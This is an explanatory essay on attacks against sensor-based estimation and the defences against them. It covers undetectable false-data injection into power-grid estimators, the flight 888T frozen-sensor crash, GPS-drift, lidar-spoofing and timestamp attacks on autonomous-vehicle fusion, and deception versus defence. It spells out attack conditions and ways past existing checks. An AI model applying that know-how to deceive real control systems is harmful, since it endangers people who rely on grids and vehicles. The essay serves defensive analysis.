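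Grid operators want to know the phase angle at each substation, meaning how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind a reference. The power flowing along a line depends roughly on the difference between the angles at its two ends, so operators can work out the angles from many power meters. In a simplified linear model, the meter readings are $z = Hx + e$, where $x$ lists the angles, $H$ describes the network and $e$ is the ordinary measurement error. The least-squares estimate and its residual are

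$$\hat{x} = (H^{\mathsf T}H)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}z, \qquad r = z - H\hat{x}$$

A bad-data test raises an alarm if the residual is too large. Now let the attacker choose any error $c$ in the angles and add $a = Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^{\mathsf T}H)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

and the new residual is

$$r_a = (z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r$$

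The estimate is wrong by $c$, but the residual is unchanged. If the honest readings would have passed the test, the false ones will too, however large $c$ is. In the pipe example, the attacker chose $c = (1, 0)$, which gives $a = (1, 0, 1, 1)$.

The test can't be tuned to catch this attack, because it measures how much the readings disagree with the model, and the altered readings fit the model as well as the original ones did. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can introduce arbitrary errors into some of the estimated quantities without detection. The attacker has to know the layout of the network and control every meter whose entry in $Hc$ is not zero, including some in guarded places such as substations.

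The security index is the smallest number of sensors that an undetectable attack must falsify. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) shows how it relates to the redundancy conditions for detection and recovery. For the two pipes the index is 3, so the defender can always detect up to two falsified sensors. Even a large grid can have a small index. If a single line joins a substation to the rest of the grid, changing the substation's estimated angle alters only the expected flow on that line and the power that enters or leaves at its two ends. An attacker who controls the few meters that measure these quantities can falsify the angle, even if the grid has thousands of other meters.

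The same trick works over time, but the false readings must also match how the system changes. In the model without noise, the attacker has to add $a(t) = CA^t c$. A constant shift in the train's position satisfies this, so the attacker can maintain it forever. A room that loses a tenth of its excess heat at every step is harder to misrepresent. If the attacker makes it seem 10 degrees too warm, the error has to shrink to 9 degrees and then to 8.1, or the readings will contradict the model.

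### What noise adds

Real sensors are noisy, so even honest readings disagree, and the defender can no longer treat every contradiction as an attack. Mishra and colleagues handle this by testing groups of sensors over a long period. If up to $k$ of the $p$ sensors may be false, they run a separate Kalman filter on each possible group of $p-k$ sensors. They then look for a group whose readings differ from its filter's estimate by no more than ordinary noise would explain.

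The chosen group may still contain a falsified sensor, but if the system is $2k$-sparse observable, every group also contains enough honest sensors to limit the damage. With enough readings, the average squared error is very likely to be almost as small as it would be using only the worst possible set of $p-k$ honest sensors. No method can guarantee better, because the attacker could make the $k$ falsified sensors report zero, and the defender would lose their information even if the defender knew which sensors to ignore.

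With three identical gauges, this guarantee sacrifices little accuracy. Averaging two readings reduces the typical error to 71 per cent of a single gauge's, compared with 58 per cent for averaging all three. The bigger drawback is the time it takes to collect enough readings. A system filling a tank over several hours has that time, but a car approaching a pedestrian may not.

In one simulation, Mishra and colleagues used five sensors to estimate 20 unknowns and falsified the readings of two sensors with random signals. Of the ten possible groups of three sensors, only the group with no falsified readings passed the test. A capable attacker would not choose random signals, so the proof is better evidence than the simulation.

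Lee and colleagues instead assume that the noise never exceeds a fixed limit, and calculate how much error an attacker can hide within it. If a water tank has three identical gauges, each normally accurate to within 1 centimetre, the formula gives a maximum hidden error in their average of about 2.7 centimetres, even if two of them give false readings. An error of that size would rarely matter in a water tank.

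Noise does much more harm when sensors barely distinguish one state from another. Suppose the only two honest sensors report $u + v$ and $u + 1.01v$, each to within 1 centimetre. Without noise, their difference would be exactly $0.01v$, which determines $v$. But noise can shift the difference by 2 centimetres, which changes the estimate of $v$ by 2 metres. The system still counts as observable, but an attacker could move the estimate a long way without producing a suspicious reading. Designers therefore have to check how precisely the remaining sensors determine the state, as well as whether they determine it at all.

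Random disturbances to the process can also help the attacker avoid detection. If draughts and open doors can change the room's temperature by 1 degree per step, he can keep the false excess at 10 degrees for as long as he likes. The model expects a fall of 1 degree at each step, but an ordinary disturbance could explain its absence. A detector that adds up the residuals would eventually show that the supposed disturbances always push the same way, though the attacker could respond by choosing a smaller false excess.

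### Why the search is hard

A defender who doesn't know which sensors are false may have to try many combinations. With 10 sensors, three of them false, there are 120 combinations, which a small computer can check easily. With 100 sensors, 10 of them false, there are about 17 trillion, and a computer checking a million a second would need about 200 days. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case without the amount of computation growing extremely fast as the system gets larger.

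Mishra and colleagues sped up the search with a logic solver that uses each failed combination of sensors to rule out others. In simulations with 15 sensors, five of them false, their method was about ten times as fast as trying every combination. This helps with medium-sized systems, but it doesn't remove the worst case.

The usual alternative is to solve an easier problem. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes two common approaches. One replaces the number of false sensors with the total size of the corrections, which a computer can minimise quickly. The other is a greedy search, which makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises earlier choices.

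Both approaches can lose information that the full search would use, as the two pipes show. When the readings were 3, 5, 9 and −2, only the true flows, 3 and 5, required just one sensor to be false. Minimising the total size of the corrections can't distinguish these flows from 3.5 and 5.5, because both pairs need corrections adding up to 1. A greedy search might start with the least-squares estimate, about 3.33 and 5.33, and discard the sensor with the largest residual, but three sensors are tied, each off by exactly a third.

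This difficulty is rarely serious for a car or a small robot, because a full search over a dozen sensors is fast. It matters much more for power grids and other large networks, where the defender may have enough honest sensors but be unable to identify them in time.

### A claim to recover from a false majority

In *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, Wei Liu (2025) claims to recover the exact state even when an attacker has falsified half or more of the sensors, which appears to contradict the theorem. Liu argues that earlier conditions were too conservative, and that it is enough for the state to stay observable after removing any $s$ sensors rather than any $2s$.

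Liu starts by correctly observing that if the defender computes the state from every possible group of $p-s$ sensors, at least one group contains only honest sensors, so the true state must be in the resulting list. He acknowledges that the defender must still identify the true state in that list, and offers two ways to do so.

The simpler method removes $s+1$ sensors at a time, so that several of the remaining groups contain only honest sensors. These groups all give the true state, so the defender looks for a value that occurs repeatedly. This method requires the state to stay observable after the removal of any $s+1$ sensors. The other method removes only $s$ sensors at a time and discards any candidate state that does not change from step to step as the model predicts.

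Both methods require noise-free readings, a fixed set of falsified sensors, and false readings that don't agree on a wrong state. In Liu's main example, the attacker falsifies four of six sensors with unrelated signals, some nearly constant and others oscillating. Two of the six candidate states are identical and correct, and the other four differ from one another. In another test, the method that checks motion recovered the state with five of the six sensors falsified.

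A coordinated attacker can defeat both methods. Suppose five gauges measure a tank whose level stays at 2 metres, and three of them are false. If the false gauges report unrelated numbers, 2 metres is the only value that occurs more than once. If all three report 2.5 metres, that value occurs three times and the true one only twice. Checking how the level changes over time doesn't help, because a constant 2.5 metres fits the model as well as a constant 2 metres.

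Liu gives mathematical conditions for such an attack, lists what the attacker would need to know and control, and concludes that it would be "very hard". With identical gauges, though, the attacker only has to add half a metre to each false reading. With different kinds of sensor, a capable attacker who knows the design could do the necessary algebra in advance. The theorem covers every possible attack, including this one, so Liu's result does not overturn it. The methods could still be useful against careless attackers and ordinary breakdowns, since broken sensors seldom agree with one another.

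### Sensors that fail together

All these results depend on $s$, the maximum number of false sensors, which nobody can measure in advance. A designer might assume that each sensor has some chance of being compromised and add sensors until a false majority is unlikely. A sensor that the attacker cannot falsify, perhaps because authentication protects its only weak point, doesn't count towards $s$.

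Suppose each sensor has a 10 per cent chance of compromise, independently of the others. With three sensors, the chance that at least two are false is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8 per cent. Now add a 5 per cent chance of a single cause that compromises all of them together, such as a fault in the software they share. The chance of a false majority becomes

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.028 \approx 0.077$$

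or about 7.7 per cent. The probabilities are invented, but they show how little extra sensors help once there is a common cause:

| Sensors | False majority, independent | False majority, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.3% |

Going from three sensors to seven makes a false majority about ten times less likely if the sensors are independent. With the common cause, the same change reduces the risk by less than a third, and adding more sensors cannot bring it below 5 per cent. A designer who already has seven sensors would do better to spend money on removing the common cause than on an eighth sensor.

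It is reasonable to assume, as a first guess, that sensors fail independently when they wear out, but not when they are attacked, because an attacker will look for whatever they share. A method that works on one gauge usually works on another from the same maker. The attacker might also target a shared network, power supply or maintenance contractor. Ten GPS receivers on one ship are hardly better than one, because a single spoofer would make all ten report the same false position.

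### Flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, stalled and crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The flight was a check before the airline returned the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand. The crash was an accident, not an attack, but it shows how one cause can produce a false majority among sensors.

The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow and measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A320's flight computers use the measurements to keep the aircraft from stalling.

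Three days before the flight, maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft with water without protecting the sensors. FlightGlobal reports that water got into at least two of the three sensors and froze at cruising altitude. According to *XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008), a summary of the accident, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed stuck for the rest of the flight. Their readings were similar, as one would expect of two vanes that stop in the same steady airflow.

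The crew later slowed the aircraft at low altitude to demonstrate that the computers would prevent a stall. According to Flight Safety Foundation, they did not know the sensors had frozen. The official report by the French air accident investigators (BEA), *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), concluded that the blocked sensors had prevented the protection from triggering. The measured angle of attack stayed at its cruising value while the real one rose.

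A two-out-of-three vote works badly here. The two frozen sensors agree, so they outvote the third, which looks faulty even though it follows the real airflow. If the two had failed separately, they would probably have stopped at different angles, and their disagreement would have been a warning.

Besides the frozen sensors, the investigators blamed the crew for improvising the demonstration and for not stopping it at the speeds in their test programme. Flight Safety Foundation adds that the pilots lacked training and experience in such flights. The same false readings might have done no harm if the crew had flown the test higher or abandoned it earlier.

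A fourth vane might not have helped either, because the workers would probably have rinsed it along with the others. The aircraft's speed was more informative. At a given angle, a wing produces about half as much lift at 140 knots as at 200, so an aircraft that slows down while flying level has to increase its angle of attack. A vane reading that stays constant while the speed falls by that much is therefore suspicious, even when another vane gives the same reading.

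## Does combining different kinds of sensor stop a coordinated attack?

The airspeed reading on flight 888T could have revealed that the vanes were frozen, because the water in the vanes did not affect it. Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, can protect a machine in the same way. A laser that adds a false car to lidar data does not add one to the camera image, so an attacker normally has to falsify the data from each sensor separately to make the car appear in both.

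Engineers adopted fusion mainly to make perception more accurate. Cameras record colour and fine detail but don't measure distance directly, while lidars measure distance but not colour. Fusion also gives some protection against attack, but how much depends on how the software combines the readings.

### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, one program finds objects in the camera image and another finds them in the lidar data. The software then compares the two lists. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, give a typical test, which projects the lidar's box $b_L$ onto the image and compares it with the camera's box $b_C$:

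$$\frac{\text{area shared by both boxes}}{\text{area covered by either box}} > \tau$$

If the overlap exceeds the limit $\tau$, the software treats the boxes as the same object. This checks only that both sensors detected something in the same direction.

The designer also has to decide what the software does when only one sensor detects an object. The table shows how many sensors an attacker must deceive under three simple rules.

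| The software accepts an object if | To add a false object | To hide a real object |
|---|---|---|
| both of two sensors detect it | 2 | 1 |
| either of two sensors detects it | 1 | 2 |
| at least two of three sensors detect it | 2 | 2 |

With two sensors, a rule that makes it harder for an attacker to add false objects also makes it easier to hide real ones. A third sensor removes this trade-off if all three can normally detect the object.

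Early fusion combines the data before the software has identified any objects. For example, the software may attach to each lidar point the visual features of the matching camera pixel, then pass the result to a single neural network. Faint evidence from both sensors can then add up to a detection that neither would produce alone. But no separate step compares the sensors. The network has learned which combinations usually indicate a car, and its designers may not know how it will respond to car-shaped lidar points on an empty patch of road. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that late fusion with fixed rules is easier to debug and that engineers can add safety rules to it.

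### A false position that grows slowly

Fusion also combines sources of position, and there the attacker can exploit the error that the software has to tolerate. Suppose an aircraft compares its GPS position with that of an inertial unit whose error may grow by one nautical mile an hour. The tolerance then grows by

$$\frac{1852\ \text{m}}{3600\ \text{s}} \approx 0.51\ \text{m/s}$$

An attacker who shifts the GPS position by 0.5 metres a second stays within the gap the check allows. After ten minutes the GPS position is wrong by 300 metres, and the allowed gap is 309 metres. For an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, a sideways shift at this rate is equivalent to a heading error of about a tenth of a degree.

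The attacker can't be sure of success, because the inertial unit has its own errors. If those errors are in the opposite direction from the shift, the gap between the two position estimates grows faster and sets off the alarm. A cautious attacker would therefore shift the position more slowly. Comparing velocities would also help the defender. A good inertial unit's velocity error builds up over many minutes, so a shift that began at full speed would stand out.

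Checking GPS against inertial sensors is much less effective if the software keeps resetting the inertial position to the GPS position. Suppose it resets every second and allows a 3-metre difference for ordinary GPS noise. Each check then starts from a position that includes the earlier false shifts, so an attacker can add up to 3 metres every second. An inertial estimate that GPS never corrects would prevent this, because the 3-metre allowance would apply to the total false shift.

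A car moving off course at half a metre a second could leave its lane within two seconds. Automated cars therefore need a position reference that doesn't drift, and many get one by matching lidar readings to a stored map.

### When GPS outweighs the lidar

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested whether combining GPS, lidar and inertial sensors could protect against GPS spoofing. It used recorded sensor data to study the positioning software in Apollo, Baidu's driving program. The software takes a GPS reading every second and five lidar positions in between, and blends them with a Kalman filter.

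In one dimension, let $x$ be the predicted position, with variance $P$, and $z$ a new reading, with variance $R$. The filter's new estimate is

$$\hat{x} = x + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(z - x)$$

and it treats the reading as an outlier if

$$\frac{(z-x)^2}{P+R} > 3.841$$

A reading that passes this test can therefore move the estimate by at most $1.96\,P/\sqrt{P+R}$. Suppose GPS readings have a typical error of 5 centimetres. If the prediction has a typical error of 2 centimetres, a false reading can move the estimate by at most 1.5 centimetres. If the prediction's typical error is 20 centimetres, the limit rises to 38 centimetres, so the same spoofing equipment can move the estimate about 26 times as far when the filter is less certain.

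Shen and colleagues looked for the most damaging attack in each ten-second window of a four-minute drive. In 76 per cent of the windows, even that attack moved the car's estimated position by less than 0.9 metres, the distance needed to take a car off a local road, because the lidar kept correcting the error. But in 14 per cent of the windows the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. This happened mostly when the filter or the lidar positioning was unusually uncertain, so the filter gave GPS more weight. Eventually the outlier test rejected the accurate lidar positions because they disagreed so much with the false estimate.

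An attacker in a following car could exploit this by shifting the GPS position slightly until the filter became uncertain, and then increasing the shift quickly. With two minutes to attack and the best settings for each of six recorded drives, at least 97 per cent of attempts produced an error large enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3 per cent produced one large enough to put it in the opposite lane. A real attacker wouldn't know the best settings beforehand. When the researchers chose settings using other drives by the same vehicle, the average success rate was 84.2 per cent for the off-road error and 80.7 per cent for the opposite-lane error. Random shifts on one recording had average success rates of 3.7 and 0.2 per cent respectively.

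In a simulator, the attack made the complete Apollo program steer into a road barrier or a stop sign. Shen and colleagues did not attack a real vehicle, and they assumed that the attacker could track the victim's position to within a few centimetres. When they tripled the expected errors in the spoofed signals, the success rates on one recording fell from 98 to 84.3 per cent and from 97 to 74.2 per cent. Their work is good evidence of a weakness in Apollo's filter, but they could not obtain any other production-quality software.

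### One object that both sensors miss

Cao and colleagues tried to hide a solid object from both the camera and the lidar by changing its shape. A sticker mainly affects the camera, but a change of shape alters both the image and the lidar points. The researchers started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and adjusted its surface until Apollo's camera and lidar networks both failed to detect it. They then 3D-printed the object.

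The attack succeeded more than 91 per cent of the time on recorded driving scenes, across three types of object. The tests on real hardware were more limited. A vehicle with a lidar drove around a printed cube 75 centimetres wide, and the lidar software failed to detect it in 107 of 108 scans. The same software detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 scans. By then the researchers had lost access to the vehicle, so they tested both sensors together on a miniature road. The camera and the lidar both failed to detect a small printed cone at 18 of 20 positions, and at 17 of 20 with another version of the lidar software.

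At full scale, the cone in the miniature test would have been only 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. At normal speed, a car that first detected the cone at that distance would probably hit it anyway. Evidence for longer distances comes from simulated data, where the attack's average success rate stayed above 95 per cent at 5 to 35 metres. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped for an ordinary cone every time.

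The attacker in this study knows exactly which networks the car uses, but the cone still shows how different kinds of sensor can have a common-mode failure. The lidar receives reflections from the cone, but the network does not recognise them as an obstacle. A car that slowed for any solid shape in its lane, without having to identify it, might avoid the collision, though it would also brake more often for harmless things.

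### Forged points in line with a real car

A single camera picture shows an object's direction but does not directly measure its distance. The object could be anywhere inside a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off that widens with distance from the camera. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) used this ambiguity to deceive systems that combine camera and lidar data by attacking only the lidar. They placed forged lidar points in line with a real car but at a different distance. The camera detects a car in that direction, so its data appear to support the forged points.

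Simpler attacks, which placed forged lidar points without considering the camera image, succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against some fusion algorithms. The frustum attack worked against all eight algorithms tested, five of which combined camera and lidar. The attacker needed only the approximate position of a real car, and a random cluster of points worked about as well as a car-shaped one. Sometimes the software matched the car in the camera image to the forged points and lost track of the real car. If the car seems farther away than it is, the vehicle behind may brake too late.

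A car's apparent size gives the defender a partial check on its distance. A car 1.5 metres high at a distance of 30 metres looks as tall as one 1.2 metres high at 24 metres, or 1 metre high at 20 metres. Software could reject a car only 1 metre high, but a false shift from 30 to 24 metres might still pass. A pair of cameras or a radar could measure the distance independently.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested more than 75 million variations of their attacks, largely on recorded driving data. They also checked that existing laser equipment could produce suitable forged points, and used the attack to deceive Apollo in a simulator. Newer lidars that vary the timing of their pulses would make forged points harder to place.

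### Forging both sensors, or delaying one

Such attacks on fusion are still rare in the research literature. Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on automated cars' perception, published between 2019 and 2025, and found only seven that targeted fusion. Some of the seven deceived only one sensor, as the frustum attack does. Of the 48 studies, 15 included real-world tests.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tried to forge matching evidence for a camera and a lidar. They took cars and pedestrians from recorded scenes and added them to 400 other scenes, pasting a picture into the camera image and matching points into the lidar data. The software detected 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5 per cent overall. They altered only the data and did not attack physical sensors. A physical attack would need an infrared projector to create the false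 object in the camera image and a second device to create it in the lidar data, in the same place and at the same time. At 60 km/h a car moves 0.8 metres in 50 milliseconds, so even a short delay between the two devices could make the false objects appear in different places.

This experiment is weak evidence against fusion. Khan and Hasan give no success rate for forging only one sensor, so they don't show whether the false picture made any difference. They describe their target as an early-fusion system using PointPillars, but Hallyburton and colleagues list PointPillars as a lidar-only detector, so the forged points could have been enough by themselves. It is also unsurprising that a detector recognises a car from a good copy of a real car's data.

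An attacker can also confuse fusion with genuine readings by changing when they appear to have been taken. Cameras and lidars record at different moments, so the software pairs each picture with the lidar scan that has the closest timestamp. It accepts the pair if

$$\lvert t_C - t_L \rvert \le \tau$$

where $t_C$ and $t_L$ are the timestamps and $\tau$ is the largest gap allowed. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describe an attack called DejaVu, which gives an old scan a newer timestamp. The software then combines it with a picture of a scene that has since changed.

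Delaying the lidar by one scan lowered a standard score for detecting cars by up to 88.5 per cent, and delaying the camera by three frames lowered a score for tracking cars by 73 per cent. The second sensor gave less protection than one might expect because the detectors relied much more on the lidar and the tracker much more on the camera.

The detection figure may exaggerate the danger. If a lidar scans ten times a second and a car is approaching at 10 metres a second, a delay of one scan puts the car's box a metre out of place. That can count as a miss, as in the ATLAS benchmark, even though the self-driving vehicle might still brake for the car. But Shahriar and colleagues also ran the attack on Autoware in a simulator, where it caused collisions and unnecessary braking.

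DejaVu requires access to the vehicle's internal network, for instance through a compromised sensor computer, so it is closer to ordinary hacking than an attack with a laser or a printed cone is. The researchers showed on a hardware test bench that it could work over the kind of network used in cars. Authenticated clocks and messages would block some versions of it, but would not stop an attacker who controlled the computer that creates the timestamps.

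### How much harder fusion makes an attack

The attacks on sensor fusion are also evidence that fusion helps. Forging lidar points without accounting for the camera mostly failed against some fusion algorithms, and random GPS shifts rarely moved Apollo's position estimate far enough to matter. Many published attacks on a single sensor would probably do much less damage to a car that compares several. An attacker who has to deceive several sensors together also has more chances to make a mistake that reveals the attack.

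If the attacker has to deceive each sensor separately, and the attempts succeed independently, the chance of deceiving them all is the product of the separate chances. For example, a hypothetical 80 per cent chance against each sensor becomes 64 per cent against two and 51 per cent against three. This calculation doesn't apply to something like the printed cone, which affects both sensors at once. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite work from 2024 in which objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar together. Adding a third sensor makes the attack harder by the greatest amount when the method used against the first two does not affect it.

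Researchers have rarely measured how much money and effort a coordinated attack takes. Equipment may be the smaller part. Shen and colleagues cite a basic GPS spoofer that cost $223, and the parts for the lidar attack on a moving car cost about $2,300. Coordinating the attacks is harder, and Khan, Islam and Hasan give this as a main reason why so few researchers have attacked several sensors at once. Preparation also takes time, but an attacker can reuse that work against other cars of the same model. Finding good settings for the GPS attack took an average of 42 simulated 90-second trips, and Shen and colleagues estimate that doing this with a robotaxi service would take at most half a day.

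### Defences against an informed attacker

A defence that stops an existing attack may fail once the attacker knows about it. Cao and colleagues tried to protect Apollo from the printed cone by smoothing or compressing the sensor data, which might erase the small details that cause the networks' errors. The best method lowered the attack's success rate to 66 per cent without making ordinary cones harder to detect. In a separate test with a bench and a different camera network, retraining that network on examples of the attack lowered the rate to 69 per cent. Neither test used attacks redesigned to get past the defences, and Cao and colleagues warn that an adapted attack can bypass all the smoothing and compression methods they tried.

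Other defences use physical rules. A solid object blocks laser pulses, so the lidar should record no points in the object's "shadow", the space directly behind it. If points appear there, the object may be fake. An attacker who knows this rule can put the forged points behind a real car, where the shadow is already empty. Hallyburton and colleagues report that the frustum attack got past existing defences against lidar spoofing, including ones that check for this shadow.

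Shahriar and colleagues argue that several existing checks would also miss delayed readings. One check compares an object's movement with its label and would flag a pedestrian moving like a car. An old scan would pass because its objects did move that way. A better check would use the vehicle's own speed. At 60 km/h, a lidar scan that is a tenth of a second old puts every stationary object ahead about 1.7 metres too far away. If the camera can measure distances well enough, comparing its distances to signs and lamp posts with the lidar's would reveal the delay.

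Shen and colleagues suggest countering GPS drift by comparing the computed position with lane markings detected by a camera. The system should raise an alarm if the computed position is centred in the lane but the camera shows the car crossing a line. Apollo already had software for detecting lane markings at the time, but used it only to calibrate the camera. The check would have to allow for deliberate lane changes and worn markings. An attacker could also alter the markings, but would then have to prepare the road as well as spoof GPS.

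Evidence for defences that combine sensors is limited. Khan, Islam and Hasan found that 16 of the 48 studies they reviewed proposed defences for fused perception, often without testing whether fusion would stop the attack. Comparing lidar with inertial readings worked well against simulated moving walls, but that result does not show how the defence would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

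### Comparing readings between vehicles

Nearby vehicles can help because they observe the same scene from different places. Forged lidar points that line up with a real car from one position will usually not line up from another. Vehicles could also compare their GPS positions, since a single spoofer often gives every receiver in range the same position. If two cars report the same position while their radars show them 30 metres apart, at least one of the reported positions must be false.

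Sharing sensor data between vehicles also gives an attacker a new way to send false information, and signatures don't prevent this if a vehicle's owner falsifies the data before the vehicle signs it. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023), Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues forged the data that one vehicle shares with others, and their attacks succeeded more than 86 per cent of the time in simulation. They also had honest vehicles compare which areas each could observe directly, which detected 91.5 per cent of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. This method needs enough honest vehicles with a view of the disputed area, so it would help much less on an empty road.

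### What to do when sensors disagree

When sensors disagree, the software can ignore one of them. This works well if there is independent evidence of which one is wrong, such as a GPS position that jumps 50 kilometres. Without such evidence, the software may ignore the accurate sensor, as Apollo's filter did when it rejected the correct lidar positions. An attacker might also jam GPS openly so that the car stops using it, and then attack the lidar while the car has fewer other readings to check it against.

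Dropping a compromised sensor also leaves in place the errors it has already caused. If a slow GPS attack has shifted the combined position estimate by 300 metres before the alarm, switching to the inertial unit preserves that error. The system has to return to an estimate from before the attack, though it may be unable to tell when the attack began, or use an estimate that GPS never influenced.

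Slowing down gives a vehicle more time to collect evidence and shortens its braking distance, which is proportional to the square of its speed. A car that needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h needs only 5 from 30 km/h. Slowing down is often a sensible response to an uncertain obstacle on a city street, but a car that suddenly slows to 30 km/h on a motorway may cause a collision.

The system can also ask a person to intervene. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins an emergency stop. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 280 metres in that time and still has to steer itself. A remote operator might see only the same falsified camera images.

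Remote staff may also be unable to handle many conflicts at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from remote staff. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars blocked traffic while waiting. An attack that caused conflicts in many cars at once could have a similar effect.

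### When a safe stop helps the attacker

If a vehicle stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker may be able to stop it by disturbing just one sensor. The false reading does not have to be plausible, because any conflict triggers a stop. This is a denial-of-service attack, which prevents a system from doing its job. Making the checks more sensitive helps detect false readings but can also make the vehicle easier to stop.

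A traffic cone on the bonnet can stop a robotaxi and costs less than a GPS spoofer, but it affects only one car at a time. A spoofer could create conflicts between sensor readings in every car within range and leave nothing on the road to remove. Stopping a delivery robot might only make a parcel late, but stopping an ambulance or blocking a tunnel would be much more serious.

Stopping can also be dangerous to the people inside. Shen and colleagues point out that if a car detects the GPS attack but cannot recover its true position, it may be unable to find the road shoulder and may stop in a motorway lane. Cao and colleagues note that even a car that brakes in time for an obstacle can be hit from behind. A car should not stop on a railway crossing, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

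Pulling over avoids some of these dangers, but it requires more perception than braking in a straight line. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Nobody had attacked its sensors, but the accident shows that a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk can cause serious harm when the car misjudges its surroundings.

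Designers can make denial of service harder by basing the response on which sensor is in doubt. If GPS conflicts with clear lane markings and a good match between the lidar and the map, a car could slow down and continue to the next exit. To stop it on the motorway, an attacker would then also have to disturb the lidar or the camera. This works only where the map is current and the markings are visible, so on a snow-covered road the car might still have to stop.

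## Does greater intelligence help the defender or the deceiver more?

More intelligent software might judge better when to trust its sensors, but attackers can use it too. Some writers expect that a superintelligent system, one far better than people at nearly every kind of reasoning, could make itself impossible to attack. No experiment has tested this, so the evidence comes from general arguments about information, attacks on weaker programs and the history of military deception.

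### The defender's case

A defender who understands the world better can check more of the implications of a false reading. Suppose an attacker makes the gauge on a half-empty reservoir show that it is full. A simple program might compare the gauge with the water flowing in and out. A better one would also work out how much electricity the pumps should use and how much bare bank a satellite picture should show. If each check has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the false reading, and the checks are independent, the reading would pass all of 50 checks about 0.5 per cent of the time. In practice several checks may rely on the same data, which would help the attacker.

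The defender can also hide sensors. In the two-pipe example, the attacker left no contradiction because he knew about all four sensors. A fifth sensor that he didn't know about would have reported the true flow in pipe A and exposed him.

A capable attacker may discover a fixed sensor, so the defender can choose new places to measure at random each day. Even an attacker who knows the whole procedure won't know which places will be chosen. Suppose a robot can carry a gauge to any of 20 places, and the attacker has arranged false measurements at 15 of them. If the robot visits five different places at random, the chance that all five give false measurements is 19 per cent. With ten places, the chance falls to 1.6 per cent.

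Finally, the defender can probe and wait. A real tank leaves tracks, uses fuel, and has a warm engine that cools after dark. The owner of an inflatable tank has to fake each of these for as long as anyone examines it.

### The deceiver's case

The deceiver chooses when to act, and can wait for fog or for a day when the defender has to decide quickly. The deceiver may also need the defender to make only one mistake. If a trick works against one machine in a thousand, a deceiver who tries it on a fleet of 10,000 can expect to fool about ten. The defender would learn of the trick from the failed attempts, but perhaps too late to stop it from succeeding elsewhere.

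He can also build a physical decoy, such as a wooden rocket launcher, which honest sensors report accurately.

Geist and Blumenthal, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, argue in *Military Deception* (2019) that AI will increase the advantage of those who hide. An army has full data on its own forces and can use it to train software that imitates them, while its enemy has to learn from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. Geist and Blumenthal imagine "fog of war machines", automated planners that would combine decoys, fake radio traffic and real equipment. Some plans might aim only to confuse. An army could even add signs of forgery to its genuine radio traffic, so that the enemy has no clean examples for training a detector.

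The machines that Geist and Blumenthal describe were conjecture in 2019. Geist and Blumenthal also acknowledge that deception uses effort an army could put into fighting, and that it is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. Their argument that AI favors the deceiver applies less well to an attacker who falsifies readings in someone else's factory, because the defender has the better data and the attacker has to learn how the plant works, as Stuxnet's makers did.

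Other writers expect AI to help the side that searches. Lin (2025) quotes several of them in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of a later book by Geist. One of them, Rose Gottemoeller, warns that sensors everywhere, combined with analysis of their data, could expose nuclear forces that now survive by hiding. Lin finds it absurd to suppose that the countries hiding those forces would not respond. Those countries know their own weaknesses and can test countermeasures in simulation, while the searcher has to plan without knowing which ones they will use.

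### When two states produce the same readings

A defender who weighs evidence correctly follows Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the state in which a launcher is real, $x'$ the state in which it is a decoy, and $y$ the readings. Then

$$\frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x' \mid y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x')} \times \frac{P(x)}{P(x')}$$

The last fraction gives the odds before the defender takes any readings. The fraction before it compares how likely the readings are in each state. If a decoy produces exactly the same readings as a real launcher, that fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose an army has 10 launchers and 30 perfect decoys. Each one has a 25 per cent chance of being real, and reasoning about the readings cannot improve on that estimate.

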